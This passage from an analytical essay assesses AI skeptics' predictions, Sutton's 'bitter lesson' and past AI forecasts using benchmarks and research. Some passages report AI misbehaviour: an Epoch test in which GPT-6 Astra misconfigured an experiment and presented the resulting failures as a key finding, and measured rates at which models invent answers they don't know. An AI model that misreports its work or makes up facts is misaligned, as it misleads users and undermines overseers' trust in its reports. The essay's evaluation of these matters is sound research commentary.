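| Is opaque | Millions of parameters without readable labels | Still true |
| Can't use background knowledge | Whether a polyester shirt would make a salad | Overturned for everyday knowledge |
| Can't tell cause from correlation | Height and vocabulary grow together in children | Disputed |
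| Assumes a stable world | Google's flu tracker missed the 2013 peak | Still a problem for predicting social events |
| Can't be fully trusted | A network took yellow and black stripes for a school bus | Partly true |
| Is hard to engineer with | Systems that work may fail on new data | Partly true |

Another scorer might score several of these differently, but the general pattern would probably hold. Claims that a network could not do a particular task have held up poorly, while complaints that networks are hard to understand, trust and build with have held up much better. Aschenbrenner's record covers only claims about particular tasks.

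Nine of Marcus's ten headings include the words "thus far," so read strictly, they describe only the state of the field at the end of 2017, and no later success could make them false. But the text under the headings often goes further. Marcus wrote that commonsense reasoning essentially lay outside what deep learning was suited for, and that no training set would tell anyone how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. Those claims apply to the future too, so it is fair to score them.

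### Claims that it can't do a task

Current chatbots can give sensible advice about the bicycle. They can also correctly answer whether you can make a salad out of a shirt, a question that, as far as Marcus knew in 2018, nobody had tried to tackle with deep learning.

The examples Marcus used in 2022 have fared no better. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus took this as a sign that the model could not reason about the most basic everyday events. The test was fair and GPT-3 failed it, but that failure was a poor predictor of what larger and better-trained models of the same general kind would do a few years later.

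Neural networks have since done well on harder tests too. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve open problems. In 2025 Marcus had dismissed a forecast about AI and mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy." That was much too strong, whether or not Schmidt's timing was right.

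Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels and had become better at exploring unfamiliar environments. This result bears directly on the worry about transfer that Marcus raised in 2018, when he cited a system that had mastered the video game Breakout but failed when researchers raised the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. A system that had only memorized its training games could not have done well on ARC-AGI-3.

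Many of these claims failed because they relied on limits that were real at the time but later moved. In the same 2018 paper, Marcus allowed that "in a world with infinite data" and infinite computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. His objection was that data are never infinite. That is still true, but developers found far more data than the networks of 2018 had used, and better ways of training on it. The small memories of the machines that Turing's contemporaries had seen were a limit of the same kind.

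This also means the failed claims are not separate trials. The same kind of model, trained on the same enormous body of text, solved the juice, shirt and bicycle problems, even though they look unrelated.

### Claims that it will stay unreliable

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, published in March 2024, Marcus went through his 2022 essay line by line and graded about twenty statements. He marked most of them "still true," a few as pending or open, and none as wrong. The grades are good partly because several of the statements weren't predictions. For instance, nothing that happened after 2022 could falsify his statements that Google's language system LaMDA was flighty and that AI had gone from fad to fad.

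He also marked as still true the statement that deep learning systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors." Developers can fix one example after another without refuting it, because some errors will always remain, so it needs a number to be scored properly.

Some of the evidence Marcus cited in 2018 was quantitative. Researchers had added a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test, such as an invented fact about a different football game, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. A recent counterpart is a measure by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, of how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. In autumn 2026 the rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

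These percentages are shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so they are easy to misread. Suppose one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, or 10% of all questions. Another answers only 30% correctly but gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, or about 3% of all questions, and leaves the others blank. Which is better depends on whether the user would rather have a wrong answer or none.

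The range across models matters more here than any single rate. The 4% rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that neural networks inevitably make things up. But one of the strongest models in the world has the 59% rate, so greater ability alone doesn't remove the problem. A skeptic in 2018 would have been right to predict that the best deep learning systems would still make things up in 2026, but wrong to claim that none could learn to hold back.

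Other evidence suggests the mistakes have changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's newest model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations." That is one experienced user's impression of one model. A test of obscure facts will turn up more made-up answers than ordinary use does. Even so, a model that invents facts only at the edge of its knowledge is much more useful than one that wrongly describes grape juice as deadly.

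Driving is a hard case to judge. In 2022 Marcus warned that if scaling did not produce safe driverless cars, tens of billions of dollars might have been wasted, and in 2024 he marked this as pending or still true. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) mentions in passing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. But such cars have relied on detailed maps and extra sensors as well as neural networks, so we can't tell from their safety record whether scaling alone would have been enough.

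### Claims that it needs other methods

Marcus called deep learning one tool among many and never said it should be abandoned. He argued for *hybrid* or *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Ordinary software works with symbols. A spreadsheet that adds two columns applies the same rule to any numbers, including ones nobody has typed into it before, and Marcus's networks from 1997 could not do that.

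Marcus's favorite evidence in 2022 was a contest to play NetHack, an old computer game in which the player explores a dungeon. A system built entirely on symbols had beaten the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one. Marcus suspected that this was because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so a network could not succeed by memorizing the board. The result still stands, but that explanation now looks weaker. Slay the Spire, a strategy game, also gives the player a new route and new cards in each run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best AI models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty.

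Marcus claims several later systems as hybrids. In February 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he pointed to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its developers had used a rule-based reward system. For some kinds of problem, a simple program checked the model's answers during training, and the training procedure reinforced the behavior that had led to right ones. The finished model is still a neural network and doesn't include the checking program, so it is somewhat misleading to count R1 as a hybrid.

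This example has a further difficulty. The 2018 paper treated the combination of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and neural networks as a form of deep learning, with all of deep learning's faults. The combination should therefore still count as deep learning when it succeeds at mathematics, as it did when it failed at Breakout.

Marcus has a better case in AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that joins a language model to a symbolic program for working out proofs. He could also point to the AI agents of 2026, which search databases, write programs and run them. Those programs manipulate symbols in his sense. But he did not foresee, or at least did not stress, that engineers would not have to build the symbols into the network. The networks learned from examples to write programs, and then used ordinary computers as people do.

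So his prediction was partly right, and how right depends on how broadly we read "supplemented by other techniques." By 2025 he was counting the need for any new technique besides pure language models as confirmation of the 2022 essay. Read that broadly, the prediction was safe, because hardly any technology advances for years without new techniques. His more specific advice, that researchers should return to building systems around symbols, has less support.

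### Claims that progress will stall

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall," and that he had anticipated this as early as 2012. He mentioned the wall again in the title of his 2022 essay, but in the text he made the milder claim that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns." He used the same phrase in a later interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*.

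Large advances followed each of these warnings. Marcus acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" in his 2024 review. In early 2025 he counted one more huge leap since the 2022 essay and noted that nobody had yet released a system worthy of the name GPT-5. OpenAI released a model with that name in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Fortune (2025) listed the disappointment among several warning signs for the AI boom. Anyone who took the release as the start of a long plateau was wrong again within about a year.

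One person made most of these warnings, for much the same reasons, so they don't count as four or five independent failures. They also came without dates. A person who warns every year that progress is about to stall will be right eventually if it ever does, and their latest warning will then look prescient. To learn anything from such warnings, we would need to know how much progress, on what measure and by when, would have counted against them.

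One of the warnings had a narrower form that has held up well. At the end of 2017 François Chollet, then at Google, said that deep learning had entered diminishing returns on the problems it had already transformed, such as vision and speech. This was plausible, because a system that already recognizes most words correctly has little room to improve. The mistake would be to infer from it that the method had nowhere else to go. (Chollet went on to create the first of the ARC tests.)

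Marcus's narrower claim, that adding data and computing power to a plain language model would not be enough, also held up better than his talk of a wall. In 2022 he cited research showing that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. Developers did eventually turn to other improvements, such as giving models more time to work on each answer. So far, though, he has been wrong about how much these additions would achieve.

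### The skeptics the slogan leaves out

Aschenbrenner's slogan applies only to deep learning, the method that won. Marcus recalls in Nautilus that before deep learning took over, the field had pinned its hopes on expert systems, then on Bayesian networks and support vector machines, and for a while on IBM's Watson. Some of these are still useful, but none became a general route to machine intelligence. "Never bet against expert systems" would have been bad advice in 1985. Marcus picked these examples to make AI look faddish, so we can't use them to estimate how often methods fail either. But they do show that skeptics will seem to have a terrible record if the reference class includes only the method that eventually won.

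Two of the most prominent early skeptics doubted the symbolic AI of their day. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s and 1970s that human skill rests on a background of practical know-how that nobody can write down as rules. Researchers who spent the next two decades trying to write such rules found some support for his argument, because their systems often worked in a narrow area but failed just outside it.

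Dreyfus made mistakes too. In 1965 he remarked that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Read strictly, the remark described the programs of 1965 and was not a forecast. His more serious error was to draw conclusions about computers in general from the limits of rule-based programs. He called his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, but neural networks running on ordinary digital computers later did many things that rule-based programs couldn't. However, neural networks succeeded partly because nobody had to write down the know-how, as his argument would lead one to expect.

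The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for a British research council in 1973. According to Marcus, Lighthill's report concluded that AI was too brittle, narrow and superficial for practical use, and it led to an "AI winter," a period of lost funding and interest. Lighthill stressed the "combinatorial explosion." A program that faces ten options at every step has a hundred sequences to consider after two steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that works on a toy problem can be hopeless on a real one. Lighthill was largely right about the programs of 1973, but his judgment would have been a poor basis for predicting what machines could do fifty years later.

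A skeptic of one AI method usually favors another. Minsky, for example, was pessimistic about neural networks but was a leading believer in symbolic AI. A full track record would include how the favored alternative did. By that standard, Minsky did badly on both methods, while Dreyfus, who had no rival system to promote, did rather well.

### Did winning make the winners overconfident?

*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that deep learning researchers learned a bad lesson from proving skeptics wrong. They had heard for decades that neural networks couldn't do certain things, then showed that the networks could, and so came to treat every new doubt as the complaint of an uninformed outsider.

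According to the essay, this was made worse because deep learning researchers tended to think they could solve any new learning problem by collecting enough examples and applying the same general method. The essay instead treats perception, judgment and social prediction as different kinds of problem, so success at recognizing faces tells us little about whether the method can grade essays or predict crime.

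Part of the essay has aged badly. It said that deep learning worked well in "a limited set of domains and tasks," that the goal of aligning a "supposedly imminent" human-level AI was fanciful, and that people were still waiting for self-driving cars. By November 2026 Mollick was calling an Anthropic model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The essay also described language-processing tasks, along with chess and Go, as highly circumscribed. One reader rightly objected at the time that language as a whole is nothing like a board game. A system that can handle language in general can at least attempt law, medicine and programming.

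The warning about predicting people's lives has held up better, since none of the successes above involve it. Narayanan and Kapoor did later correct their wording, however. They had written that experts were surprised to hear that AI struggles to predict the future, and they added a note calling the paragraph oversimplified. They said the experts were surprised by how low the measured accuracy was.

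Their other lasting point was that a system that does well on a test may still be far from able to do a job. Machine learning researchers, they wrote, were used to declaring a problem solved when a system did well in the lab, but "the last 10% is 90% of the effort." *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) examined this gap. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models eleven tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The two best models met 65% of those standards on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models, a mistake that would require an employee to redo the work.

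In the next round, a few weeks later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But the best average, Claude Fable 5.2's, had risen to about 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a large gain in under a month.

Results on paid freelance work show a similar pattern from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, well enough that a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best agent's rate as 2.5% when the index began and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Both skeptics and optimists can cite these results, since agents still fail more than four projects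 in five but the success rate has risen sixfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed the kind of doubt they express. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had warmed to this view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it, since the view was never meant to rest on a disappointing model.

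They go further in a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, where they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They attribute the main delay to people and organizations. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody finds a faster way to test drugs. The record of failed claims about what networks can't do is little help in judging this argument, because the argument doesn't depend on networks being unable to do any particular task. The relevant record would be how long hospitals, courts and companies took to absorb earlier technologies.

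Kapoor and colleagues still hold one doubt like those of earlier skeptics. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They write that agents cannot do such research "yet," and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. This is better than most past skepticism because readers will be able to see whether the claim fails and roughly when.

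Anyone who keeps score this way also has to keep track of the tasks that AI passes. Before its October test, Epoch had included a task that asked for a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch removed the task and now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing it was sensible, but if a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing everything left in the test.

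## Has computation always beaten built-in human knowledge?

Another popular argument uses the track record of AI methods, rather than the record of what skeptics said about them. According to this argument, researchers keep building human knowledge into AI systems, and simpler methods that use more computation keep beating those systems. People call this the *bitter lesson*, after *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short blog post by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective."

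Sutton bases this on four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying. In the long run it stops helping and even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach of putting more computation into search (trying out many possibilities) and learning (improving from examples or experience). His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

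He also proposes a cause, the falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if their computing power will never grow, which would make adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Suppose a team's hand-written rules help as much as a computer ten times faster would. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, a rival without any rules matches the team's present performance in less than seven years.

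But the team can also buy the faster computers and keep its tenfold lead. The rival can overtake it only if the rules hold the team back. Sutton says that in practice they do, because they complicate a program and make it worse at using extra computation, and because working on them takes time away from methods that scale. He presents this as a tendency and grants that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other." His claim that rules hold a team back is harder to check than the price of computing, and most of the disputed cases depend on it.

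People also read the lesson in two ways. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a modest reading, that methods based on human knowledge have historically lost to methods based on computation, from a strong one, that scale is all you need. Sutton's post partly supports both. He writes that using computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run," but he also wants researchers to build in "meta-methods" that can discover things for themselves, and people have to invent those methods.

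### What won at chess and Go

Sutton describes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a win for "massive, deep search" over methods that used human understanding of chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, give a fuller account in *Deep Blue*.

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and judge who is ahead. Deep Blue searched with 480 special chips, which examined 126 million positions a second on average in the longer searches and close to 200 million in quiet positions. It judged positions with an evaluation function that had over 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. Michael Nielsen describes one of them in his notes on Sutton's post. A rook is worth more on a file with no pawn in its way, and Deep Blue gave about half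 that extra value to a rook whose blocking pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game of the match.

An earlier version of the machine had lost to Kasparov a year before, which allows a rough comparison.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Typical positions searched per second | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
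| Evaluation features | About 6,400 | Over 8,000 |
| Result against Kasparov | Lost 2–4 | Won 3.5–2.5 |

Campbell and colleagues thought the search was already good enough, and spent "the vast majority" of their time between the matches on the evaluation function. Some of the new features fixed weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. Doubling the speed probably mattered less than it sounds, because looking ahead by one more move for one player takes roughly six times as much work, even with good pruning. Twice the speed therefore adds less than half of such a move to the twelve or so that Deep Blue already managed in three minutes. But the evaluation function and the speed changed at the same time, and each match lasted six games, so comparing the matches can't settle which change made the difference.

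Other experts divide the credit differently. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, attribute the progress of chess programs mainly to faster hardware. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, attributes the success of game programs to new algorithms and a better understanding of the problems, as well as to hardware. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems right. In an ordinary program, each added feature slows the search, but Deep Blue's chips evaluated a position in a fixed time, so its builders could add more knowledge without slowing the search.

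In 2017, twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero did without the human features. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and beat the best existing programs. In Go, the move away from human knowledge took only a year. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from a large collection of human games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games, beat that version by 100 games to 0.

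So Sutton was right about where chess and Go would end up, but his account leaves out the hybrids that won first. Nielsen's main objection is that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so it doesn't help a researcher decide what to build now. He guesses that a program built like AlphaZero but limited to 1997 computers would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He admits he has no evidence for this, but AlphaZero's training used thousands of specialized chips, each far faster than anything available then.

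Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, cites a later example from chess. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had fallen behind Leela, a self-taught program in the style of AlphaZero. Stockfish's programmers then trained a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best and added it to their own fast search. Stockfish overtook Leela and can run on a phone.

Breunig counts this against the bitter lesson. It does undermine the strong reading, that the biggest model always wins, but it supports the modest one. The small network took over the job of judging positions, which Stockfish had done with hand-written chess knowledge, and the programmers later deleted the hand-written version. That left search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends.

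### Speech and vision

Sutton's first example from speech recognition is a contest that the American defense research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models and much more computation, and Sutton says that these won. The result was less clear-cut than that, because Harpy, the system that met the contest's targets, searched a large network that its designers had built from a restricted grammar and hand-made pronunciations. The later history fits Sutton's account better, since statistical models took over during the 1980s and neural networks after 2010.

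Sutton says that modern vision networks have discarded hand-designed features and "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances." Those notions still include a lot of human knowledge. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the whole image to detect the same pattern everywhere. A unit connected to every pixel of a 200-by-200-pixel image would need 40,000 adjustable weights, while a five-by-five filter needs only 25, which the network reuses at every position. The designers have built in the knowledge that a cat looks the same in the left corner of an image as in the right.

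In *A Better Lesson*, published about a week after Sutton's post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replies that this human design is the very essence of such networks. He says that making a network learn it from scratch would take many times more computation. He points out that people also choose the network's architecture and training method, collect and label the training images, and design special chips to run the result. Brooks considers it sleight of hand to say that the machine did without human knowledge when people supplied it in a different form.

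Later events weakened some of these points. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, with very little built-in knowledge of images. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. This is the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge helps until there is enough data and computation to do without it. The transformer has also since become the standard choice for text and is common for images and sound, although Brooks wrote that most problems needed a network designed specifically for them.

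Brooks's point about training data has lasted better, but the kinds of human work he lists are not equivalent. A rule about rooks helps only at chess, and a network learns little from a label on one photograph, whereas a single architecture can serve thousands of tasks. Sutton objects to knowledge that people must add piece by piece for each subject, not to clever general designs, so Brooks's list is mainly a reply to the strong reading.

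### The cases Sutton didn't choose

Sutton says his four fields are among the most prominent of many examples, so he chose them to illustrate a conclusion he already held. The fields also aren't fully independent. AlphaZero succeeded at both chess and Go with one method, and deep learning took over both speech and vision within the same few years, so the four wins may amount to about two independent ones. Breunig adds that all four fields have a clear measure of success and are easy to represent as data, which isn't true of, say, running an office.

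Sutton left out Cyc, which would have strongly supported his argument because it is a very clear case of hand-added knowledge that stopped producing gains. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to write down common sense by hand as statements in a logical language, such as that a person who has died stays dead. He hoped that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would be able to read and learn the rest by itself. The project took over a thousand person-years and produced more than twenty million statements. Cyc found some commercial uses but never became the general reasoner Lenat had hoped for, while language models picked up most everyday common sense as a by-product of training on text.

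One counterexample, from Nielsen, is splitting a large number into its prime factors, where he says mathematical understanding has contributed far more than faster chips. The simplest method tries every possible divisor up to the number's square root, so every two extra digits multiply the work by ten. If computers doubled in speed every two years for fifty years, they would become about 33 million times faster, but this method could handle numbers only 15 digits longer. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number. They used many computers, but the job would have been impossible without a far better algorithm.

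Nielsen anticipates the objection that factoring isn't AI. He replies that if AI means whatever human understanding has trouble with, the bitter lesson becomes true by definition. He also remarks that nobody uses deep learning to make a pocket calculator. Neural networks now write a lot of software, but that software still follows explicit rules. These examples limit the lesson to problems for which nobody knows a good exact procedure, a large class and probably the one Sutton had in mind.

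Physics is a harder case for the bitter lesson. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable once researchers build in the relevant symmetries. For example, a molecule's energy doesn't change when the molecule is rotated. A network without this symmetry built in has to learn it separately for many orientations, which takes far more data and computation. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested in reply that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject "is weak or hard to express mathematically." This refinement is useful because the molecule's symmetry has no exceptions, so building it in can't limit a program the way a rough guide with countless exceptions, like the rule about rooks, eventually does.

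DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won the main contest for predicting protein shapes in 2020, looks like a success for built-in knowledge. Its designers made it compare related proteins from many species, because parts of a protein that change together during evolution are often in contact. They arranged its calculations to help its estimates for any three parts of the protein fit together, as the sides of a triangle must. They also built rotational symmetry into the component that produced the final shape.

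Its successor, AlphaFold 3, came out in 2024 and dropped some of this built-in knowledge. It relies less on the comparison between species and places the atoms directly, with no built-in rotational symmetry. To compensate, its designers rotated the training examples at random so the network would learn that orientation doesn't matter. They kept the triangle calculations. The trend was therefore in Sutton's direction, but much of the biology stayed, and some of the knowledge removed from the architecture came back through the training data, as Brooks would have expected. Both systems also learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

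### Twenty years of vision papers

Drawing cases at random is one way to avoid arguments over which ones were chosen. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) sampled about 200 papers a year from the 2005 to 2024 proceedings of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models used each paper's title and abstract to score it from 0 to 10 on five aspects of Sutton's lesson, including preference for learning over hand engineering, for search over rules of thumb, and for methods that improve with more computation.

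The scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, while the scores for search did not. Papers closer to the bitter lesson tended to get more citations, but the link was weak. A paper's total score explained 17% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale) among papers from 2015, the year with the strongest link, and almost none among those from 2021.

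The random sample is an improvement on hand-picked examples, and it shows that the shift in vision research was broad. But it measures what researchers wrote about, and a field can move toward a method because it works or because it is fashionable. Citations don't separate these reasons, since people also cite what is fashionable. A direct test of Sutton's claim would compare how well the two kinds of method performed on the same tasks as computing power grew.

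The scoring has problems too. No human expert checked it, and the three models' scores barely agreed on one of the five aspects, whether a paper favored fundamental principles. The result for search is especially hard to interpret. The models' instructions listed gradient descent as a kind of search, and gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks. If the models had followed the instructions closely, the score for search should have risen along with deep learning. Yousefi and Collins conclude that search-based methods had made little progress in vision, but the models may have missed gradient descent because authors no longer mention it in abstracts.

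### Are language models a confirmation?

An essay on the economics site Econlib cites AlphaZero, computer vision and language models such as GPT-3 as evidence that Sutton was right about scaling. Sutton had drawn his lesson from games and vision, and AlphaZero was already famous when he wrote, so AlphaZero and computer vision can't also serve as tests of it. Language is the only new case of the three, and GPT-3 came out a year after his post.

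GPT-3 seems at first to support Sutton's lesson. Earlier language systems contained rules and structures that linguists had worked out over decades, and GPT-3 did better with a general architecture, a huge amount of text and a great deal of computation. Rogers thinks this overlooks the knowledge in the data, since Sutton's post is mainly about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system. Language models are trained on text that people wrote, so scaling them up has increased their dependence on human knowledge. Rogers compares selecting training text to raise scores on particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

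On this view, chess and Go are misleading models for language. A program can generate as many games as needed by playing itself, and each game has a definite result. But a person has to write a text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers adds that text written by a language model doesn't solve the problem, because the model's knowledge also came from people.

Sutton shares some of this doubt. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge." He wondered whether they would reach the limits of their data and be replaced by systems that learn from experience.

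This makes it hard to use the lesson to predict the future of language models. If they keep improving, people will call them the greatest success of general methods, and if something else replaces them, people will say they lost because they depended on human knowledge. The lesson's record will look perfect either way, because people will decide whether language models count as a general method after seeing how they did.

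Rogers's argument is strongest for things that only people can supply, such as what a court decided last week or how teenagers in Glasgow talk. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where models can train against automatic checks, as DeepSeek's R1 did, which is much closer to what Sutton wants. Rogers distrusts the early scores on FrontierMath because OpenAI had access to the benchmark's data, but that access can't explain how models have since solved problems that no mathematician had solved. People still choose the practice problems and write the programs that check the answers, and Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever's view that this stage of training takes more knowledge engineering than the original training on text.

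Today's language models may turn out to resemble AlphaGo, which started from human games and improved by playing itself. A version that used no human games followed within two years. Nobody has yet built a competitive language model that learns without human text, and it isn't obvious how one could learn English without it.

### Better algorithms

Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This counts against the view that only scale matters. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A reply to backslashN on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) notes that the largest models could still have used more, because the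 claim covers only "most" of the models.

An outside estimate also gives algorithms a large share. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* like this:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Models in the same family were trained with the same methods and data, so comparing those of different sizes gave an estimate of *k*, about 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln *F* reduced by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing the computation by e^1.77, or roughly six.

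Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, so by this estimate better algorithms provided slightly more than half of the gain. The remaining 0.25 units would require computation to grow by a factor of about 4.5 each year.

The estimate is very uncertain. It is based on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the plausible range for the yearly saving is from a factor of 1 (no algorithmic progress) to a factor of 50. In terms of capability, the share due to algorithms could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths. The term *b* also includes everything other than the amount of training computation, so if a developer found better training text, the formula would count that as a better algorithm, although Rogers would call it better human knowledge.

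The credit may not even divide cleanly between new techniques and added computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique saves about a tenth of the computation in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Most of that benefit exists only because the computation grew, so it results from both the technique and the added computation.

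These findings count against the strong reading. As a reader of the Econlib essay pointed out in a comment, they count much less against the modest one, because Sutton calls for better general learning methods. The gains would count against him if they came from subject-specific knowledge that developers had built into their models, but neither Kaplan's statement nor the estimate by Ho and colleagues separates the two kinds of improvement. Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with his claim about algorithms because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments.

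### What a known cause adds

By Laplace's rule, four wins out of four give a 5/6 chance that general methods will win in the next field, or 3/4 if the four wins amount to only two independent cases. We can't use the rule to work out when they will win, or whether the next field is like the others. The cause Sutton gives for the wins helps with both problems.

A general method might beat the experts' rules in some field only with a thousand times more computation than anyone can afford. If the price of computation halves every two years, the method becomes affordable in about twenty years, which happens to be the gap between Deep Blue and AlphaZero. If better algorithms also cut the computation it needs sixfold each year, the wait drops to less than four years. These figures give a rough idea of how long "ultimately" might be, but they assume that the method already exists, and in 1997 nobody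 knew how to write AlphaZero. Sutton acknowledges this in passing when he says that the computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use."

The cause also explains some of the awkward cases. We should expect hybrids like Deep Blue to win when computation is scarce, so they contradict only the claim that computation *always* beats knowledge. Exact knowledge, such as a symmetry in physics, can stay useful however cheap computation gets, because it saves work without introducing errors. And cheaper computation doesn't by itself produce more of the human text that language models learn from, so the wins at chess and Go are weak evidence about what happens when that text runs out.

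This is more useful than the list of wins to someone deciding whether to write rules into a program. Rules of thumb for guessing what an angry customer wants will probably be a waste of effort within a few years, if they aren't already. A table of tax rates is different because even a general method with unlimited computation would have to look the rates up.

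## Do decades of wrong AI forecasts discredit today's?

People who distrust current AI forecasts often start with Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Simon, one of the founders of AI, published the prediction with Allen Newell in 1958, and it came true about thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. They also cite Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then the head of Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driver's license at 16. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep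 learning would outperform them within five years.

The usual conclusion is that anyone who now expects human-level AI within ten or twenty years is probably wrong as well.

### The misses in context

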